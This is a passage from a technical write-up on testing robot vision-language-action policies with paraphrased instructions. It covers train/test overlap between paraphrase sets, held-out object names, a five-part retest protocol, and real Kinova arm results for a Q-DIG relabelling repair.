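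It is better to use different language models to write the training and test paraphrases, though the two sets can still overlap. Claude wrote CoBoVLA's training paraphrases and Gemini wrote those in LIBERO-Para, and 74 sentences appeared in both. CoBoVLA's developers removed those 74 from the training set. Their filter ignored capital letters and punctuation but would keep a sentence that differed by one word, so the training set could contain "set the bowl on the cooktop" while the test contained "place the bowl on the cooktop". The prompt for the training paraphrases also asked for hints, questions and statements of need, which are among LIBERO-Para's own categories. The score of 81.1% therefore shows how CoBoVLA handles new sentences of familiar kinds. To estimate how it would do on less familiar ones, its developers could group the test paraphrases by their similarity to the nearest training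 paraphrase and compare success rates across the groups.

To test whether a policy copes with new names, the auditor has to hold whole words out of training. A developer might repair the "burner" failure by training on "burner" and "cooktop". Another sentence with "burner" would then show whether the policy had learned that name. Testing whether it can work out a name it was never taught would require a word absent from all the training sentences, such as "hob".

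A narrow test can also hide the problem. On ten handwritten paraphrases, one per task, ParaVLA succeeded in 91% of rollouts, one point below its score on the canonical instructions. Nearly all of these paraphrases keep the usual object names, as in "switch the stove on". On the full LIBERO-Para set, the same policy scored 72.5%.

Test data can also leak in through the choice of tasks. Watts and Cui state that none of their 12 test tasks contributed to the rules, but they give the number of contributing tasks as 228, which is the size of the whole pool including those 12. The tasks they describe add up to 216 (8 in simulation and 208 from recordings). The figure of 228 is probably a slip in the text, and a list of the tasks behind the rules would confirm this.

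A full retest runs the old and the repaired policy from the same starting states on five sets of instructions:

- The canonical instructions, to find out what the repair cost.
- Unseen wordings from the generator that supplied the training instructions.
- Wordings from a different language model, with some object names that the training set lacks.
- Wordings from people who haven't seen either set.
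- Instructions for other tasks in the same scene, to check that the policy still uses the words.

For a retrained policy, the comparison should include a control copy given the same amount of extra training on the original wordings, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. The auditor should withhold at least one set of instructions from the developers until they have chosen the final version. If they pick the best of ten versions by their scores on the test instructions, the chosen version's score will be too high.

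### The repaired policy on a real arm

Srikanth and colleagues also tested relabelling on a real Kinova arm, in the Coke-can trials mentioned earlier. They built a simulated copy of the scene and ran Q-DIG in it for three iterations. They then trained one OpenVLA-OFT policy on real demonstrations with the original instructions, and a second on demonstrations relabelled with Q-DIG's instructions. Each result below comes from ten attempts.

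| Instruction | Simulation | Real arm, original training | Real arm, relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 10 | 9 | Not reported |
| "Meticulously exert force…" | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| First list of steps | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| "I'm going to need you to…" | 4 | 5 | Not reported |
| Second list of steps | 10 | 10 | Not reported |

The second policy hadn't trained on either of the two instructions in its column. The rise from 0 to 7 successes is very unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.003), although with only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The change from 8 to 9 could easily be chance.

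The repair therefore worked for at least one new sentence on real hardware, using wordings found by a search in simulation. However, both test sentences came from Q-DIG, as did the training instructions, so the trial has the same weakness as the simulated tests. A more serious gap is the lack of a result for the original instruction, "push the coke can". In simulation, the same method lowered scores on the original instructions by 3.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 12.2 for GR00T. Ten more attempts with the original instruction would have revealed any large loss on the real arm.
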